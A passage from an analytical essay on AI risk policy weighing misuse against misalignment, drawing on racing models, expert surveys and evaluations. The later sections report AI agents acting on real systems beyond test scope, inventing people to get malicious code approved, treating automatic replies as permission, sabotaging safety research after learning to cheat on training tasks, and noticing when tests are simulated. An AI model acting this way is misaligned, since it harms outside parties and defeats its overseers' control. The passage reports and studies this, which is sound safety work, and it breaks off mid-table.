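The formula also shows how much worse a merged project could be before the merger stopped helping. As a hypothetical example, suppose six developers each have a 2% chance of causing a misalignment catastrophe over some period, and that their failures are independent. The chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.98^6, or about 11.4%. If the government merges them into a single project that also has a 2% chance, the risk falls to 2%. The merger would still reduce the risk if the project were more careless than the companies, as long as its chance of causing a catastrophe stayed below about 11.4%.

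This margin assumes that developers fail independently, but frontier developers use similar methods and hire each other's staff, so their failures are not very independent. Suppose there is a 2% chance that a training method they all use produces a deceptive system once models become capable enough. Then either all six fail or none does, and the risk is 2% whether there are six companies or one project. Merging them doesn't reduce the risk, and it increases the risk if the single project is even slightly more careless. An intermediate case may be more realistic. If each developer has a 1% chance of failing through a flaw they all share and a 1% chance of failing through a mistake of its own, the total risk for six is about 6.8%, so merging reduces the risk only if the single project's chance of failure is below that.

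Counting organisations instead of attempts may also be wrong. If the 2% is the risk of each large training run, and the merged project does six runs, it faces the same 11.4% risk as the six companies did.

A similar calculation works for misuse. Suppose the takeover reduces outsider misuse from 5% to 1%, and that insider misuse starts at 0.5%. Adding these small probabilities gives 5.5% before the takeover. Afterwards, the total is 1% plus the new probability of insider misuse, so the takeover no longer reduces the total once insider misuse reaches 4.5%. That ninefold increase could happen because the people in charge would now control the country's only frontier project and perhaps its police. The sum also treats all catastrophes as equally bad. If a lasting dictatorship by insiders would be worse than a terrorist attack by outsiders, the break-even point is below 4.5%.

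Outsider misuse falls because of guards, vetting and closed access, all of which the government could impose on six separate companies. If it did only that, the misalignment risk would stay at 11.4%. The misalignment risk falls in this example because the government also reduces the number of independent chances to fail, which a programme against terrorists has no particular reason to do.

### From companies to countries

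Merging a country's AI developers into one would still leave at least the foreign competitors. In 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to race for AGI. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue against such a race while accepting the premises of the case for it. They assume that states are rational, well informed and mainly concerned with survival, and that the first state to build superintelligence (AI that vastly exceeds people at nearly all intellectual work) would gain a decisive military advantage.

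If so, they argue, a rival state would regard the project as a threat to its existence and might attack the data centres before the system was ready. Better security doesn't solve this problem, because a rival that can't keep up by stealing the model weights has more reason to attack. A state that avoids war may still lose control of its system. If it keeps control, the few people in charge gain the same overwhelming advantage over their fellow citizens as the state has over its rivals.

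On misalignment, Katzke and Futerman argue that the race is most worth winning in the circumstances where the winner is most likely to lose control, though they take no position on how likely a loss of control is overall. They point out that a superintelligence would give a decisive advantage only if it were far ahead of every other system in the world, which suggests that AI had been improving extremely fast. Rapid improvement leaves little time to work out how to control each new system.

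A rational state might race to build superintelligence despite the risk to human survival. In one example, the United States thinks there is a 10% chance that its own superintelligence would escape control and threaten human survival. It also thinks there is a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States does not, and considers that outcome just as bad. The United States therefore goes ahead, because 10% is the smaller risk. An agreement that reduced the chance of China building one to below 10% would reverse the decision.

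Whether states can reach such an agreement depends partly on what kind of game they are playing. In a prisoner's dilemma, each country does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer mutual restraint. In a trust dilemma, each prefers to hold back if the other does and races only if it expects the other to race. Katzke and Futerman think that the dangers of a race turn it into a trust dilemma. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, start with a prisoner's dilemma and revise it in steps. These are the payoffs to one of two countries:

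| Version | Both hold back | Race alone | Both race | Hold back alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case for racing, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reconstruct it | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| With the dangers of a race added | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| With doubts about whether the winner could dominate | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Katzke and Futerman | 10 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Under Katzke and Futerman's figures, a country should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one in nine chance that the other will also hold back. They therefore believe inspections could work even if they were far from perfect. They also expect a superintelligence project to be hard to hide because it would need enormous data centres, though they admit this could change if developers learn to spread training over many sites.

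In the third row of the table, a country that races does as well as one that holds back if its rival holds back, and better if its rival races, so the payoffs alone don't give it a reason for restraint. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that only the order of the numbers matters, and they rely on a further claim that a country's choice influences its rival's. They argue that racing persuades the rival that it must race too, whereas a country that holds back can still use deterrence or offer an agreement. They take no stand on what a country should do if its rival is certain to race regardless, because they consider that situation unrealistic.

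Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, identify three risks: losing the race, provoking a war and losing control of the AI. Two of the three also wrote the earlier paper, so the papers provide little independent support for each other. But the newer one has useful evidence on whether there is a race to win. They find little sign in China's public words and conduct that it is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. They also note that Washington has repeatedly loosened its export controls on advanced chips, which a government bent on winning would be unlikely to do. If they are right, announcing a national project as a race could prompt China to start racing.

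They also think that countries could share what they learn about alignment, since no state benefits when its rival loses control of a superintelligence. During the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Having several developers helps here, because one may find a method that the rest can copy. A merger that removes five chances of failure may therefore also make it less likely that anyone finds such a method.

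*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) extends the argument about self-interest with a mathematical model of why self-interest could lead countries towards a moratorium on superintelligence.

### The argument that a lead buys time

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, drew the opposite conclusion from the danger of misalignment. In June 2024 he wrote that "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver", because the United States could use part of its lead to work on alignment when it mattered most. Rendall and colleagues quote him to disagree, but the racing model gives his argument some support.

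Suppose every team knows everyone's capability and the leader is ahead of the runner-up by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the runner-up can win only by cutting its own safety below s − Δ. Winning is then worth slightly less than s − Δ to the runner-up, while letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). These are equal when s = Δ/e, so that is the highest safety the leader can choose without giving the runner-up a reason to overtake it. Doubling the lead doubles this safety level, up to the maximum of 1.

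This gives the best argument in the model for merging a country's companies. In another invented example, enmity is 1, the top American company has a capability of 2, the second American company has 1.9 and the best Chinese company has 1.2. The leader's margin is only 0.1, so it chooses a safety level of 0.1 and runs a 90% risk of disaster. If the two American companies merge and keep a capability of 2, the margin over the nearest rival becomes 0.8 and the risk falls to 20%. The country had a large lead all along, but the leading company could not use it for safety while another American company was close behind. A safety rule that bound both American companies equally could do much the same without a merger.

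In this model, security against theft helps prevent both misuse and accidental misalignment. If a rival steals the leader's weights and catches up, Δ falls towards zero and the leader becomes less cautious. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that AI companies will soon be able to keep out the best-resourced state spies. They also doubt that a small lead would be enough to dominate a rival, since a system may need to be many steps ahead.

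The model doesn't cover how a team gets its lead, because it treats capability as a matter of luck. In Aschenbrenner's argument, a country has to gain its lead by moving faster, which may use up the time the lead was supposed to provide. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give the example of racing that doubles the speed of development, which leaves researchers half as long to study the systems at each level of capability before more powerful ones replace them. Supporters of racing reply that progress in alignment depends on having advanced systems to study, and perhaps to do some of the research. That may well be true, but it isn't a reason to hurry past each generation of systems once it exists. Many safety tests also lose most of their value if competition keeps a laboratory from stopping when it sees a bad result.

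Finally, a lead makes AI development safer only if the leader chooses to use it for safety. Rendall and colleagues object that Aschenbrenner seems to assume that Washington would treat safety as an important goal, while the Trump administration has talked about global dominance in AI and shown little concern for alignment. In the racing model, the leader always uses its spare margin for safety because it knows the exact probability of disaster and wants to avoid one. A government that thought misalignment was science fiction would see no reason to slow down, however far ahead it was.

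## Expert surveys and forecasts comparing the two risks

Suppose a government takeover of AI development halves the misuse risk and raises the misalignment risk by a quarter. Whether it reduces the overall risk depends on how large the two risks were to begin with. Nobody can measure either probability, because neither catastrophe has happened. The best available substitute is the opinion of informed people, which several research groups have surveyed.

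### How safety researchers divided existential risk

*Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (Clarke, Carlier and Schuett, 2021) is the most direct comparison of the possible causes of an existential catastrophe, meaning one that kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. The survey went to 135 researchers at leading AI safety and governance organisations in August 2020, and 75 replied. Respondents were asked to assume that an existential catastrophe due to AI had occurred and to estimate the probability of several explanations. Their answers therefore don't measure how likely they thought such a catastrophe was.

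Three of the explanations involved misaligned systems. In the first, a single hostile AI quickly becomes able to dominate the world. In the second, developers accidentally train many AI systems to seek influence, and these systems eventually push humans aside. In the third, AI systems pursue goals that are easy to measure instead of what people care about, and humanity permanently loses some of its influence over the future. The other two were a war that would not have ended in catastrophe without AI, and misuse of AI outside such a war. Respondents could also choose "other scenarios".

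The median estimate was between 10% and 12.5% for each of the five named scenarios and 20% for "other scenarios". The median respondent gave the three misalignment scenarios a combined 50%, four or five times the figure for misuse. The war scenario also involves deliberate harm, since the catastrophe comes from the deliberate use of weapons. Counting all of it as misuse raises the total for deliberate harm to between 20% and 25%, about half the figure for misalignment. By these estimates, a government that prevented all misuse outside war would leave nearly nine-tenths of the existential risk in place.

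However, the respondents disagreed widely. Every scenario received 70% or more from at least one respondent, while 64% of respondents gave three or more scenarios 10% or less each. Their median confidence was 2 on a scale from 0 (random answers) to 6 (complete certainty). The question was also unclear, because its definition technically covered a nuclear war that an aligned AGI would have prevented if anyone had built one in time. One respondent remembered being unsure whether to count such cases, and Clarke and colleagues admitted that they should have clarified this.

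The survey's respondents worked in a field that grew up around the fear of misaligned AI, although 69% said they had become less worried about a single hostile system since joining it. They answered more than two years before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so their responses are now mainly of historical interest.

### Asking AI researchers about extinction

AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed a much broader population several times since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2024) describes the 2023 round, in which 2,778 published AI researchers took part. Some of them estimated the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The question had three versions, and no one saw more than one.

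| Cause named in the question | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |

The survey can't be used to divide extinction risk between misuse and misalignment, because changing the question's wording shifted the median by as much as the original estimate. The median was 5% for extinction from AI advances in general (first row) and 10% for extinction from losing control of AI (last row), so subtracting the second from the first to estimate misuse gives minus 5%. Losing control is only one of the ways in which AI advances could cause extinction, so it can't be more likely than all of them together. No individual was inconsistent, because different people answered each version. Perhaps naming a cause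 made the outcome easier to imagine. The 2022 round produced the same two medians, so this was probably not just an unlucky sample.

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, was among roughly 20,000 researchers whom AI Impacts invited to take its survey. He declined after reading the questions because he thought many were written from an "AI-doomer" perspective, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. Only 15% of those invited took part. That rate is not unusual for a large survey of experts, but if many others declined for the same reason, the results exaggerate how worried the field is.

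In the 2023 round, Grace and colleagues also asked 1,345 participants how much concern various misuse scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. For AI that lets dangerous groups make powerful tools, such as engineered viruses, 73% answered "substantial" or "extreme". The same share gave those answers for authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations. The first scenario is misuse by outsiders and the second is misuse by insiders, so the results give governments no reason to treat dangerous groups as the only misuse problem. These answers can't be compared with the extinction estimates, though, because a scenario may deserve concern for being likely, for being terrible, or for both.

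The same researchers seem torn about misalignment. They considered eleven traits that some leading AI systems might have by 2043, and the median respondent gave only one of them, taking actions to attain power, less than an even chance. Yet 54% called the alignment problem very important or one of the most important in the field, and 57% thought it harder than other problems in AI.

### Ratings of near-term catastrophe

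*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports expert ratings of misuse and misalignment on the same scale. The study used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and may then revise their answers. Over three rounds in late 2025, 272 experts estimated how much harm each of 24 risks would do by 2030. The worst level, "catastrophic", meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to something like democracy.

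The experts estimated the probability of catastrophic harm twice, first assuming that governments and companies would carry on as they are, and then assuming that they would make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to reduce the risks.

| Risk | Carrying on as usual | With pragmatic efforts |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Centralisation of power | 18.0% | 11% |
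| Misalignment | about 17% | 9% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |

The experts' estimate for weapons and cyberattacks, the category closest to outsider misuse, is slightly higher than their estimate for misalignment. The difference is too small to mean much, since the 95% confidence interval for weapons and cyberattacks runs from 15.1% to 27.5%. The categories also overlap. "Dangerous capabilities" covers harm from both malicious people and misaligned systems, and an AI system that helps somebody make a bioweapon could belong there or under weapons. Adding up the rows would therefore count some catastrophes twice. Experts also rated only the risks they knew about, so partly different groups judged misuse and misalignment.

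The second column is relevant to whether the same safeguards would reduce both risks. The experts thought reasonable efforts would cut the risk from weapons and cyberattacks by about 43% and the risk from misalignment by about 47%. If they are right, society can reduce both substantially without waiting for a scientific breakthrough. But Saeri and colleagues barely defined these efforts, and experts thinking about misalignment presumably imagined efforts against misalignment. The figures therefore do not show that a crackdown on terrorists would reduce the risk from misalignment by as much.

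National security officials would probably have a large say in any government takeover. Between April and July 2026, *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 111 American practitioners, 87% of whom had worked for the government. Asked to choose the three greatest AI threats to national security, 72% included misuse by adversaries, such as AI-enabled biological or cyber weapons, while only 39% included humans gradually ceding agency to AI.

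The same respondents gave a median estimate of 33% for the chance that AI would operate outside human control within ten years, though the middle half of the answers ranged from 15% to 75%. Only 40% of respondents saw at least a 5% chance that AI would kill 10 million people or more by 2050, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026). The typical respondent therefore saw a substantial chance that AI would escape control but put the chance of it killing on that scale below 5%. These views could be consistent, since a program that kept copying itself across the internet might be impossible to remove and still kill nobody. Alternatively, some respondents may never have compared their two answers.

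Tkeshelashvili and colleagues recruited people through professional networks, which probably favoured those who already took AI seriously. Even so, the answers suggest that such officials would probably start by building a programme around keeping AI away from adversaries, and treat the behaviour of their own systems as a secondary concern.

### How the ranking changes with severity

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, held a tournament on existential risks in 2022. Specialists who took part put the chance of human extinction from AI this century at roughly 3%, the figure Saeri and colleagues cite. Superforecasters, generalists with strong records on shorter-term questions, gave much lower estimates.

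*Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the May and June 2026 results from the Forecasting Research Institute's more recent panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. The Institute defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of the world's population within five years. If AI progress is slow, the median expert puts the chance of an AI-related catastrophe at 0.08% by 2030 and 2% by 2100. If AI matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks by 2030, the estimates rise to 1% and 10%. Even that 1% is far below the Delphi study's 21% for weapons and cyberattacks over nearly the same years. Much of the gap must come from the definitions, since a cyberattack that cost $100 billion and killed nobody would count in the Delphi study but not under the panel's definition.

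The Forecasting Research Institute did not split these figures between misuse and misalignment, but it asked what would cause a smaller disaster, with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. The median expert gave a 62% chance of one by 2050. Forecasters most often expected it to come from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure. They named deliberate weaponisation by humans less often. Many of those infrastructure errors, such as one that burns out a power line, would be neither misuse nor misalignment.

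Putting the studies together gives a rough idea of how severity affects the comparison:

| Severity | Misuse | Misalignment | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or similar damage, by 2030 | 21% | About 17% | Saeri and colleagues |
| Existential catastrophe, as a share of the total from AI | 10–12.5% | 50% | Clarke and colleagues |

The misuse and misalignment risks are nearly equal at the lower level, but misalignment is much larger at the higher level. The difference is large enough that the hypothetical takeover reduces overall risk in the first row and increases it in the second. In the first row, halving the misuse risk removes 10.5 percentage points, while raising the misalignment risk by a quarter adds only about 4. In the second row, the takeover removes at most 6.25 of every 100 points of existential risk and adds 12.5. A minister might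 therefore reasonably support the takeover to prevent a million deaths this decade, or oppose it if they care most about human survival.

The two rows come from different experts, five years apart, so some of the change may be unrelated to severity. None of these recent surveys had the same respondents estimate the probability of an existential catastrophe from misuse and from misalignment. The 2020 answers remain the closest to a direct comparison, but they are weak evidence for a decision this large.

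Lasting tyranny is hard to rank by deaths. If AI progress is rapid, the Forecasting Research Institute's median expert sees a roughly 25% chance that at least two of today's eight largest democratic economies will become authoritarian by 2040. That is higher than the same panel's 10% for an AI catastrophe by 2100. But the 25% forecast is about how an index will classify countries, and an authoritarian government can fall. A regime that used AI to make itself permanent would be much worse, and perhaps an existential catastrophe, since it could ruin humanity's prospects without killing many people. None of these panels estimated how likely that is. A government takeover of AI might encourage this kind of insider misuse.

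The 2022 tournament had separate questions on engineered pathogens and AI. Comparing the answers shows which technology forecasters fear more, but not whether a government should worry more about malice or carelessness. Pathogen forecasts are a poor substitute for forecasts about misuse, because somebody could engineer a pathogen without AI or release one by accident, and people can also misuse AI to attack a power grid or stage a coup. AI forecasts are a poor substitute for forecasts about misalignment, because they may include attackers who used AI to design a virus. Some members of the 2026 panel argued that AI is becoming so entangled with every route to catastrophe that it is hard to imagine one without it.

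### Who answers, and how well they forecast

Who is surveyed can affect the results more than what the respondents know. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience at a Harvard event gave a median answer of about 50% to one of the AI Impacts extinction questions before the event began, ten times the figure for AI researchers. People who attend an event on AI risk are likely to be worried about it already. The gap may also partly reflect slight changes to the question's wording, the use of ranges instead of a blank space for answers, and considerable progress in AI since 2023.

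Expertise in building AI doesn't guarantee a reliable estimate of its risks either. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) finds that many AI experts know little about the central concepts of AI safety. In the AI Impacts survey, people who had thought more about the risks tended to give higher estimates. They may have learned something the others had missed, or studied the subject because it already frightened them.

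Estimates of small probabilities are especially sensitive to how the question is worded. Grace and colleagues cite a related study in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI were lower by a factor of nearly a million when the question included the odds of some other rare events. AI researchers may be harder to sway, since they work with numbers, but they are not known to be good forecasters. Between the 2022 and 2023 survey rounds, about fourteen months apart, their average forecast for human-level AI moved 13 to 48 years closer, depending on the wording. Forecasts of extinction also lack the quick feedback that weather forecasters get, and nobody could check one that came true.

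When a survey asks the same people about both risks, their ranking of the two is probably more reliable than either estimate, because a pessimistic respondent will tend to exaggerate both. Using the ranking doesn't correct for bias if all the respondents come from a field founded to study one of the risks.

### Whether misuse comes first

People who put misuse first make an argument about timing that relies less on these numbers. They argue that misuse becomes dangerous at a lower level of AI capability. Someone who wants to release a virus already has a motive, a plan and the physical ability to act, so an AI system only has to supply the missing knowledge. A misaligned system with the same goal would have to make the plan itself, hide it from its developers and find a way to act in the physical world. Somebody could also probably have ordered a slightly weaker system to attempt anything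 that a misaligned system could do against everyone's wishes.

Of the 25 experts in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks who answered specialised questions for the Institute for Security and Technology, 70% expected AI to increase the risk of bioweapons meaningfully within three years. Trials that measure how much AI helps novices in a laboratory can test part of this belief. AI-enabled crime and fraud are already an established risk, according to AI Governance Tracker's summary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts. The report also includes loss of control among the threats, but fraud is more useful as evidence because it happens every day. It is still weak evidence about mass killing, which requires very different skills.

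The usual reply is that the earlier danger may not be the greater one. An attack using a system weaker than an AGI could kill an enormous number of people, but probably not everyone, and the survivors would still face the risk of misalignment. Suppose there is a 2% chance that misuse ends civilisation before anyone builds an AGI, and that otherwise an AGI is built and has a 10% chance of destroying humanity. The risk from misalignment is then 98% of 10%, or 9.8%. The order of the two dangers therefore has little effect on their ranking unless the earlier catastrophe is likely to end civilisation.

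The two risks may not arrive one after the other, either. In the summer of 2026, several frontier models broke out of the limits their testers had set and acted against real systems, well before anyone had built a system that could take over the world. Early misalignment can therefore do modest damage at the same time as early misuse.

Some who put misuse first also hope that solving it would largely solve misalignment. They argue that a system that refuses to cause a massacre even when a cunning criminal orders it to will surely not cause one unprompted. That would follow if the refusal came from a settled aversion to massacres. But a developer can also get refusals by training the system to recognise suspicious requests, or by screening customers before they can use it. Neither method gives the system better goals, and a government that had tested only for refusals might not know whether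 they came from the system's goals or from these safeguards.

Timing may matter most because it affects politics. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert gives a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union will restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Some of the institute's forecasters doubted that AI would ever kill 10% of humanity because they expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules first. If the first such disaster is a terrorist attack, legislators will probably write rules about customers, stolen model weights and dangerous answers, and may leave misalignment for later.

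## Experiments and evaluations on misuse and misaligned behaviour

Researchers can test some of the steps that would lead to a catastrophe, though not the catastrophe itself. They can give novices a laboratory and an AI model and see how far the novices get, or give a model a hard task and see whether it breaks the rules. Some of these tests also indicate whether a safeguard against malicious people would restrain a misaligned system.

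### Novices in a laboratory

AI models now beat experts on written tests of biology, which is one reason people fear that terrorists will use them to make pathogens. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this knowledge helps beginners with laboratory work. In the summer of 2025, the researchers randomly divided 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, into two groups. One group could use the internet but no AI tools. The other could use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without their safety classifiers, which are separate programs that scan what users ask and what a model does, and block anything that looks dangerous.

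Participants had 39 four-hour sessions for five tasks that together imitate building a virus from its genetic sequence, using a kind of virus not known to cause disease. They received no laboratory training except in safety, and had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The main measure was how many completed the three core tasks: four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) and five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

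This is weaker evidence than the trial's size suggests, because so few people in either group succeeded. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. Given the rate they saw without AI, they calculate that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

The partial results suggest that AI helped a little. In the AI group, 69% grew cells to the required standard, compared with 55% of the others, and the group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimate that AI multiplied a novice's chance of completing a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They used this analysis because completion rates were low, so it deserves less trust than a planned analysis.

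The models often recommended the wrong materials, and novices may not have known enough to notice. People who used the models more were no better at growing cells, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

A real attacker would also have to buy supplies, set up a laboratory and combine the steps into one project, none of which the trial required. But he might have scientific training, as some members of Aum Shinrikyo did, and Hong and colleagues point out that experts are better than novices at recognising a model's mistakes. Models have also improved since 2025. The trial gives little reason to think that restricting access to the models of that summer would have prevented many attacks by amateurs, but it did not test what a trained group could do with the models of late 2026. The difficulty of laboratory work would also hamper a misaligned system.

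### Newer results in biology and hacking

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, has reported larger effects in biology. According to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, published in December 2025, AI systems were helping non-experts do laboratory work that they could not have done before. This is consistent with the trial if a model can help a novice with individual procedures but not get them through the whole sequence. AISI also found that safeguards were improving, though every system it tested was still vulnerable in some way. Its testers needed several hours to find a general way around one model's safety rules, compared with minutes for the previous generation.

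Hacking is easier to test because a model can do the whole job itself. AISI built a simulated company network called Zero Energy, with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in, and told models to take control of its research section. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. GPT-6.2 Astra typically took about 15 hours and cost $168. OpenAI reports that Astra found and used two previously unknown software vulnerabilities in one of the company's own tests.

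AISI had switched off the models' safeguards for Zero Energy. The network was small, had no security staff to respond to an attack, and had some standard Windows protections turned off. AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation.

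Even so, the result matters for both risks, because both depend on what a model can do. Keeping this capability out of a model would reduce both risks, but it would also make the model much less useful for defending networks.

### How a narrow change can produce a misaligned model

*Emergent Misalignment* (Betley et al., 2025) found that a small change to a model's training can cause misaligned behaviour that has little to do with the change. The researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and the assistant supplies code with security holes, without mentioning them. The model then gave hostile answers to unrelated questions, such as that AI should enslave humans. On a set of questions the researchers had selected, it gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, while the original model never did.

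According to a summary in the later paper *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and the open model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. It did not appear when the examples contained secure code, or when they presented the insecure code as teaching material. This suggests that the apparent intention behind the code mattered more than the code itself. The model may have learned to act like an assistant that would secretly sabotage a user's program.

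Other researchers have reproduced the effect. Turner and colleagues (2025) trained models on bad medical, financial and sporting advice, and got misaligned answers up to 40% of the time. A team at OpenAI found that further training on a few hundred harmless examples reversed the misalignment.

These experiments show that someone can create a misaligned model without meaning to, although a chatbot that says humans should be slaves is still a long way from a system that tries to enslave them. A thief who trains a stolen model to write malicious software might get one that is hostile in general, including to him. A careless engineer could get the same result from a bad dataset. Controls on who may alter a model, and checks on the data they use, therefore help prevent both misuse and accidental misalignment. This makes securing model weights somewhat more useful against misalignment than it would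 be if it only made it harder for models to copy themselves.

Guards and passwords do not protect a model from its own developers, though, and ordinary training can have similar effects. In a study Anthropic published in November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues showed a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tasks. They then trained it on tasks from Anthropic's own training programme, where the cheats earned full marks. When the model learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in ways that nobody had rewarded. When asked to help with code for research into detecting such cheating, it sabotaged the work 12% of the time.

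Standard safety training made the model behave well in conversation, but it still misbehaved as a programming agent. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable removed most of the wider misbehaviour, even though it continued to cheat. This closely resembles the result with teaching material in Betley's experiment, where the same behaviour also did less damage when the model had a legitimate reason for it.

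MacDiarmid and colleagues had made the cheats easy to learn, so their 12% is not an estimate for ordinary models. But opportunities to cheat are common in training, and AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all its tests of cyber capability. Anthropic later tested the effect of cheating on a more capable model, using a simplified simulation of the attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI platform Hugging Face. None of the eight production models it tested carried out the attack, but a variant of Claude Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had trained to cheat did so in 38% of runs.

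Anthropic also made a mistake of this kind with a real product, Claude Mythos 5. It trained two versions of the model. The first included exercises to teach it appropriate limits, such as an impossible task in which the model was rewarded only for accepting failure. The second left these exercises out, partly because of weak evidence that they made the model lazy. The second version scored slightly worse on alignment tests, but employees found it much more usable, so Anthropic chose it. The company now thinks leaving the exercises out was a mistake that probably contributed to the model's unusual misalignment. Nobody involved intended harm, so vetting staff would not have prevented the mistake. A government laboratory might face less pressure to please customers, but its officials would presumably want a usable model too.

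### Agents that went beyond their instructions

Mythos 5 was also responsible for most of the misbehaviour in AISI's *Incident Report*, which describes an evaluation that went wrong in July 2026. AISI had set seven models to solve hacking exercises on two simulated networks, in a total of 122 runs. It gave them open internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers to measure the most the models could do. In 10 of the runs, agents acted a total of 19 times against real people and organisations outside the exercise. In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to persuade a maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no real-world harm from any of the runs.

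These actions are a limited kind of misalignment, in which a system pursues its task by means nobody intended. They are not evidence of a secret long-term goal, because the agents were still trying to solve the exercise.

AISI acknowledges that its own choices contributed to the misbehaviour. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it could not succeed without going beyond the exercise. AISI also had not explicitly forbidden the agents to deceive people or misuse the internet, though OpenAI says the prompt identified the networks in scope and named several systems that were out of scope. But some agents misbehaved even when they had everything they needed to solve the exercise as intended.

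Simon Willison, a software developer, found it "entirely unsurprising" that models with open internet access and no cyber classifiers attacked real targets. Those conditions explain why the attacks were possible, but not why the models behaved so differently. Mythos 5 misbehaved in 9 of its 43 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35, while the other five models did not misbehave in a total of 44 runs. The contrast is less convincing because the runs were not independent. One agent left public instructions and accounts that later agents found and used.

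AISI has since studied similar behaviour in a simulation, again with the cyber classifiers switched off. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), Astra completed an attack on software outside the scope of the test in 29.2% of its runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of its own, and the older GPT-5.5 never did. Astra often asked for permission first and received an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic. Astra still occasionally attacked other systems after AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope.

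These percentages may overstate what Astra would do outside a simulation. According to the news site Transformer, AISI cautioned that the model often considered whether its surroundings were simulated, and a model might reasonably attack a target it knows to be fake. But AISI also noted that other companies' models had attacked real systems after wrongly describing them as simulated.

Anthropic replayed parts of incidents in which Claude models had broken into real companies' systems, changing the evidence the model saw. Claude Opus 4.7 continued to engage with its target in about 69% of replays. A notice on the target saying that access was forbidden reduced this to about 23%, and a clear prohibition from the operator reduced it to zero. Mythos 5 was harder to stop. Making its surroundings look more real had little effect, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. A clear instruction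 is therefore a simple and effective safeguard for some models, but it would be unwise to rely on it for all models.

More capable models do not always behave worse. In another of Anthropic's simulations, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, while the newer Claude Opus 5 did so in 31% and Claude Mythos 5.1 in 33%. Anthropic's automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour, so the difference between models is more informative than the rates. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, by Souly, Kirk and colleagues, tested four frontier models in a more ordinary setting, as coding assistants on safety research. It found no confirmed sabotage, though two of the models often refused to help with the research.

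### Would the missing classifiers have stopped the attacks?

AISI's results do not show whether the misuse safeguards it had switched off would have stopped the misaligned agents, because they do not include a comparison of the same agents with the classifiers on and off. AISI says that OpenAI's standard safeguards are designed to block the kind of attack that Astra made, but a safeguard can fail to work as intended.

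Anthropic used records of three of its own incidents, none of them the one at AISI, to check whether various safeguards would have reacted. Its cyber classifiers are meant to stop users from harming others with Claude. Another classifier blocks dangerous actions by programming agents, whatever the user intended. The third safeguard reviews both the model's actions and its written reasoning afterwards for sabotage and extreme recklessness.

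| Safeguard | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.7 | Internal research model |
|---|---|---|---|
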